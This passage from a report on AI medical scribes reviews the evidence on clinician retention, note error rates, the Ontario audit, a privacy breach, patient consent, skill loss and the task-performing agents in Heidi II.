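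Such a study would also have to be large. If, for illustration, 7% of clinicians left each year and scribes reduced this to 5%, researchers would need about 2,200 clinicians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. The Wisconsin trial had 66 clinicians in total and lasted 24 weeks. Rotenstein and colleagues had nearly enough adopters, but their estimates are most robust for only the first five months, and they didn't measure burnout or departures. None of the studies in this section shows that scribes keep clinicians in their jobs.

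It is still reasonable to think that scribes could help keep doctors from leaving, because burnt-out doctors are more likely to leave and scribes probably reduce burnout somewhat. The potential savings are large enough to justify studying this. Olson and colleagues cite estimates that replacing one doctor costs an American employer between US$800,000 and US$1.3 million. If scribes kept one doctor in a hundred from leaving each year, they would save employers US$8,000 to US$13,000 a year for every doctor who had one. Large hospital groups could start with their existing records of who has a scribe and who has resigned.

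## Errors, privacy and patients' consent

Accuracy was the most common worry in the global survey. Firmin-Guion reported that 68% of clinicians were concerned about hallucinations and accuracy, 59% about patient privacy, 47% about over-reliance on AI and 41% about the erosion of clinical judgement. Employer guidance could help with all four, though not equally. A hospital can negotiate privacy terms that a single doctor can't, but its policies can't guarantee that a tired doctor will notice when the AI leaves out a sentence.

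### What goes wrong in a note

Suppose a woman sees her GP about tiredness and mentions that she has lost weight. Her husband, who is in the room, says that he takes tablets for anxiety. An AI scribe could get the note wrong in several ways:

- It invents content. The draft says she has diabetes, which nobody mentioned.
- It omits content. The draft leaves out the weight loss.
- It misattributes content. The draft lists the anxiety tablets among her own medicines.

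*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which doctors reported errors like these. On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 5, the doctors gave a 4 to both an invented diagnosis of diabetes and a missing discussion of weight loss and fatigue, and a 2 to an error involving a spouse's anxiety medication.

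### How often drafts contain errors

The 31 doctors in the Davis pilot used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. They rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit, and found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and misattributed or accidentally included content in 9.3%. About 32% of the rated drafts had at least one problem, but only 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

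Hallucinations, or invented content, were rarer than omissions but more often dangerous. Doctors gave 9 of the 41 hallucinations a harm rating of 4 or 5, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions. But the doctors were volunteers judging their own visits from memory, so they could have missed omissions of things they had forgotten.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes. Some were recordings of British GPs with actors as patients, some were American encounters, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no access to patient records, which in many hospitals would have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities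 and dates, the figure was 24.8%.

The two studies' overall rates, 32% and 31.3%, are probably close by chance, because the result depends heavily on how strictly errors are counted. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a strict instruction, it accepted 9.3% of a sample of possible errors, compared with 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. The published 31.3% is more likely to be too low than too high, because a doctor on the research team upheld 20 of 21 accepted errors but thought all nine of the rejected ones they reviewed were genuine. An independent clinician's smaller check gave a similar result.

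Some researchers count sentences instead, which produces much smaller numbers. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of 12,999 sentences in which 1.47% were hallucinated, and 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment. That sounds far better than one note in three, but the two can describe equally accurate software. If every sentence in a 25-sentence note had an independent 1.47% chance of being invented, the share of notes with at least one invented sentence would be:

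1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁵ ≈ 0.31, or 31%

About 15% of notes would have a clinically significant error. A hospital comparing two vendors' error rates needs to know whether each rate is the share of notes with errors or the share of sentences with errors.

In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 UK GPs who used AI scribes, 44% found errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation, and 52% considered the errors minor or insignificant. GPs saw more errors when several people were in the room or the patient had a complex history.

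### The Ontario audit

News reports in 2026 about errors by Canadian AI scribes come from the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, had sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Products from all 20 approved vendors made errors. Nine invented content, such as "no masses found", and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key mental health details in at least one test, including six that missed them in both.

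These are shares of products, not of notes. A scribe that got the drug wrong once counts the same as one that would get it wrong every day, so the audit doesn't show that scribes record the wrong drug 60% of the time. The tests may also have made the products look better than they are. Vendors produced the notes offline, so they could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result, though they had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited the notes.

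Supply Ontario's scoring is harder to defend because accuracy counted for 4% of the total score and a presence in Ontario for 30%. A vendor could win approval with zero for accuracy, and the approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for it.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that the errors happened in testing and not in appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is true but not very reassuring, because Supply Ontario saw those results before it approved the products. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, doctors who use scribes argued that the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified claims was a bigger problem than the hallucinations. Heidi wasn't on Ontario's list in January 2026, so the audit probably doesn't cover it.

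| Source | Material | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts from real visits | Drafts with any problem | 32% |
| Taylor and colleagues | The same drafts | Drafts with a potentially serious error | 5.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from recorded or scripted consultations | Notes with at least one verified error | 31.3% |
| *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* | 12,999 sentences | Invented sentences | 1.47% |
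| Auditor General of Ontario | Two simulated consultations, 20 products | Products that invented content | 9 of 20 |

None of these results is a rate for Heidi, but even a low rate would matter at its scale. If each of the 2.7 million weekly interactions produced one note and 1% of the notes contained a serious error, that would be 27,000 notes a week. If clinicians then caught nine out of ten, 2,700 would still reach patients' records. (The 1% and the nine out of ten are only illustrations.)

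### Why review misses some errors

A clinician easily catches a draft that makes no sense. In the Dutch-language clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). Plausible errors are much harder to notice. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues tested, the clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The note said "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the maximum dose but looks like an ordinary prescription. Two of the three scribes also wrote up physical examinations for telephone appointments.

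Omissions are even harder to spot, because the draft doesn't show what is missing. The GP has to compare the draft with her memory of the conversation, and if she reviews 20 notes in the evening, she may no longer remember that the third patient had lost weight.

Even a clinician who reviews notes carefully can't catch an error that she heard and believed during the appointment. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated appointments that contained 20 interpreting mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and the other repeated 12. Of the ten mistakes in interpreting what the patient said, one scribe repeated eight and the other repeated all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would probably approve those notes, and might have made the same errors in notes she wrote herself.

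Checking notes still removes many errors. *For the record*, a 2026 review, reports that in research on older speech-recognition software, human checking cut the share of notes with significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. There is much less evidence about checking notes drafted by AI scribes. *From authoring to editing* argues that published studies have measured time and workload but not whether clinicians catch errors in the drafts.

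The amount of editing is a poor proxy for whether doctors read the notes. In the Davis pilot, doctors changed nothing in 14.9% of the notes for which the vendor had data. About two thirds of the rated drafts had no reported problem, so doctors could have read all the unchanged notes and correctly left them alone, but the data would look the same if they had signed them unread.

The 47% who worry about over-reliance may have more reason to worry as scribes improve. A doctor who finds a mistake in every third draft knows she has to read them all, but one who finds a mistake in every fiftieth will probably start to skim. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 77% of clinicians said they verify AI's output, mostly by consulting trusted databases or following its citations. Those methods work for a question about a drug interaction, but a GP can't use them to check whether a scribe correctly recorded what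 her patient said.

Useful employer guidance would be more specific than "check every note". Fox and colleagues found that the largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines, so clinicians could check those first, then the diagnosis and the plan. They could finish notes before the next patient where possible, and take extra care when a consultation involves an interpreter or several people. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended making doctors confirm in the software that they had reviewed each note. This would make responsibility clearer, but doctors could still confirm a note without reading it.

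A better safeguard is for a second clinician to compare a sample of notes with the recordings. That requires keeping the recordings, at least briefly, which makes privacy harder to protect.

### Where a recording goes

An AI scribe usually sends the audio to the vendor's servers, and the language model that drafts the note may run on another company's servers. By the time the clinician files the note, the conversation may exist as audio, a transcript, a draft and a final note, and the hospital may control only the final note. Heidi says it doesn't store recordings, but that statement doesn't cover the text.

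How long the vendor keeps each version depends on its terms, which an employer can negotiate. But official approval doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the vendor's claims. In Ontario, 11 of the 20 approved vendors hadn't submitted an independent security audit or certification, and the evaluators accepted vendors' word that patients' data stayed in Canada.

On 23 September 2024, the transcription tool Otter.ai joined an online meeting of liver specialists at an Ontario hospital without notice and recorded them discussing seven patients. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) traces the breach to a calendar invitation. A doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023 still had the meeting in his personal calendar because he had used his private email address, against hospital policy, and the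 organiser had never removed him. When he installed Otter.ai on his own device, it found the link and joined the meeting, then emailed the participants a summary and access to the transcript.

The recipient list had 65 people, and the transcript included patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. Fifty-three people confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the former doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the data, but he didn't respond. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario told the hospital that it should have asked Otter.ai directly.

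The hospital later blocked such tools on its network and rewrote its policy and training to cover AI. Those steps would probably have done little to stop a former employee who was using his own device. Removing him from the invitation would have worked, and so would requiring the host to admit each participant, which the commissioner recommended. Employer guidance on AI is therefore not enough on its own, and in this case ordinary account management mattered more.

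Doctors worry less about AI tools that come from their employer. The American Medical Association found that 71% were concerned about patient privacy with tools that their institution didn't provide or sponsor, compared with 42% for institutional tools. These figures measure doctors' trust in the tools, not how safe the tools are, and the Ontario audit is a reason to be careful about equating the two.

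### What patients think, and what they agree to

Heidi found that 75% of clinicians believe their patients are open to AI in their care. This is about right for note-taking but too high for some other uses. Among the 254 American patients in the Wolters Kluwer survey, 73% were totally comfortable with AI taking notes, but only 48% with AI diagnosing and recommending treatment on its own. Women were less comfortable than men with both (69% against 78% for notes, and 36% against 61% for diagnosis).

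In the same survey, 74% of patients were worried about data privacy and security. If this figure and the one for comfort with AI note-taking are both shares of all the patients, at least 47% were comfortable with AI note-taking but also worried about their data.

Patients who have experienced a scribe mostly like it. Tan and Heng surveyed 39 patients in Singapore, of whom 69% said the doctor focused on them more and 62% would recommend the tool to other doctors. *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes*, a much larger evaluation, found that most patients thought the scribe was helpful and wanted it used again. But most of its respondents were 70 or older, its response rate is unknown, and it didn't ask about privacy. Patients who had refused a scribe wouldn't have had any experience of one to report.

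Clinicians ask for consent face to face, with the software ready to start, so they may overestimate how willing patients are. A patient who needs a prescription may say yes to avoid an awkward moment. In NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026), a reader who had agreed to a recording wrote that "in hindsight I feel a little freaked out".

Before the recording starts, patients need to know what the software will produce, which company will process the conversation, how long the company will keep it, and that saying no won't affect their care. They need this information whether the rules require informed consent, as in Australia, or only notice and a chance to refuse, as in England. Relatives and interpreters in the room need it too. Patients should also be able to pause the recording before discussing something sensitive.

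A clinician who signed up alone may not know all the answers. Employer guidance could help a lot here with little effort. A clinic could put the answers in its appointment reminders, so patients would have time to think and wouldn't have to refuse their doctor in person.

### Loss of skills

Erosion of judgement means becoming less able to do the work without AI, which is different from over-reliance, or failing to check AI's work. In the American Medical Association survey, 88% of doctors had at least mild concern about skill loss. They worried more about others than themselves, with 70% somewhat or very concerned about students and trainees, 40% about colleagues and 28% about their own skills. Concern about their own skills was more common among doctors with less than ten years in practice (35%) than among those with more than 30 years (21%). Wolters Kluwer found that 74% of clinicians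 and 68% of patients were concerned about deskilling.

Fear of skill loss doesn't show that scribes cause it, and direct evidence is lacking. *From authoring to editing* points out that published studies don't measure whether doctors keep the reasoning skills they have traditionally developed by writing notes. The concern is plausible for trainees. To write an assessment, a trainee has to decide which symptoms matter and how they fit together. If a scribe drafts it first, she may only decide whether it sounds right. An experienced doctor who has made those decisions thousands of times probably has less to lose from a tool that only records them.

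A hospital could test this by randomly assigning trainees to write their own notes or use an AI scribe for a year, then asking both groups to assess new cases without AI. Until someone does, it would be sensible for trainees to write some notes unaided and to state their own assessment before reading the AI's draft. Employers and training bodies are better placed to require this than individual supervisors, who may set different rules.

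### Should patients refuse?

The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, published *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care* on 4 December 2026. In it, Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) argue that clinicians' review doesn't guarantee accuracy, that saving time isn't the same as improving access to care, that scribes risk deepening inequality, and that their adoption serves commercial interests at the expense of privacy.

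The first two arguments are well supported. Clinicians do miss errors when they review notes, and those who adopted scribes in the five-site American study saw an average of only half a patient more a week. The evidence on inequality is incomplete. Scribes repeat interpreters' mistakes, and Ontario didn't ask vendors for the results of bias tests, such as tests of how well their products recognize speech in different accents. Doctors in the Davis pilot reported bias in only 4 of 356 notes, but a doctor reading one note at a time can't see whether a scribe makes more mistakes for some groups of patients.

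The best-known reply came from one of Heidi's respondents, whom Firmin-Guion quoted on the survey's download page: "what are the risks of not using it?" The question is fair because clinicians also make errors in their notes, especially when they write from memory at the end of the day. But the available comparisons don't favour AI. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. They also cite a comparison of eleven AI scribes with human note-takers, in which the AI notes scored lower on every measure of quality. The stronger argument for AI scribes is that they ease the burden on clinicians and let them look at the patient.

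The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), another Canadian think tank, published a working group's more moderate view that inaccuracies are a manageable risk with "procurement discipline and human review". Ontario had shown little procurement discipline when it approved its vendors.

The evidence doesn't support advising patients to refuse every AI scribe. Serious errors appear in a minority of drafts, and clinicians correct some of them. But an individual patient loses little by refusing, since the doctor can write the note herself. Refusal is most reasonable when the clinic can't say who will keep the recording, or when the appointment depends on an interpreter.

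### What Heidi II adds

Heidi unveiled Heidi II on 28 September 2026. According to Heidi (2026), its software had been identifying about 10 million follow-up tasks a week from 2.8 million visits and handing them back to clinicians. Heidi II can carry out such tasks itself. For example, a clinician can ask it to find every patient overdue for a blood test, and an agent plans the work, does it and returns the result for review. Practices can schedule agents to run across whole patient lists, and the software can operate the health record, calendar, inbox and patient portal.

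This makes errors in notes more consequential. One common error that Fox and colleagues found was recording a planned test as already done. In one case, the patient still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception, but the note recorded that the clinic had performed it that day. A doctor who reads this note later might ask about the result and discover the mistake, but an agent searching for missing tests could skip the patient.

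Besides the text, clinicians therefore have to check whether the agent used the right patient's record, what it sent and to whom, and whether it left anyone out. Omissions are the hardest to catch, as they are in notes. If an agent finds 980 of the 1,000 patients overdue for a test, the list will look complete, and the clinician won't see the other 20 unless she runs a separate search. Pennic reports that the software also remembers clinicians' edits and preferences, which saves them from repeating corrections but could reproduce their bad habits.

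Heidi says that clinical judgement remains with the clinician and that approval controls depend on the workflow and on settings that "the clinician or organisation" chooses. In a practice with no guidance, each clinician may have to decide alone which tasks an agent can complete without approval. An employer should at least decide which actions always need a person's approval, starting with anything that reaches a patient or changes treatment, and keep a log that distinguishes the agent's actions from the clinician's.
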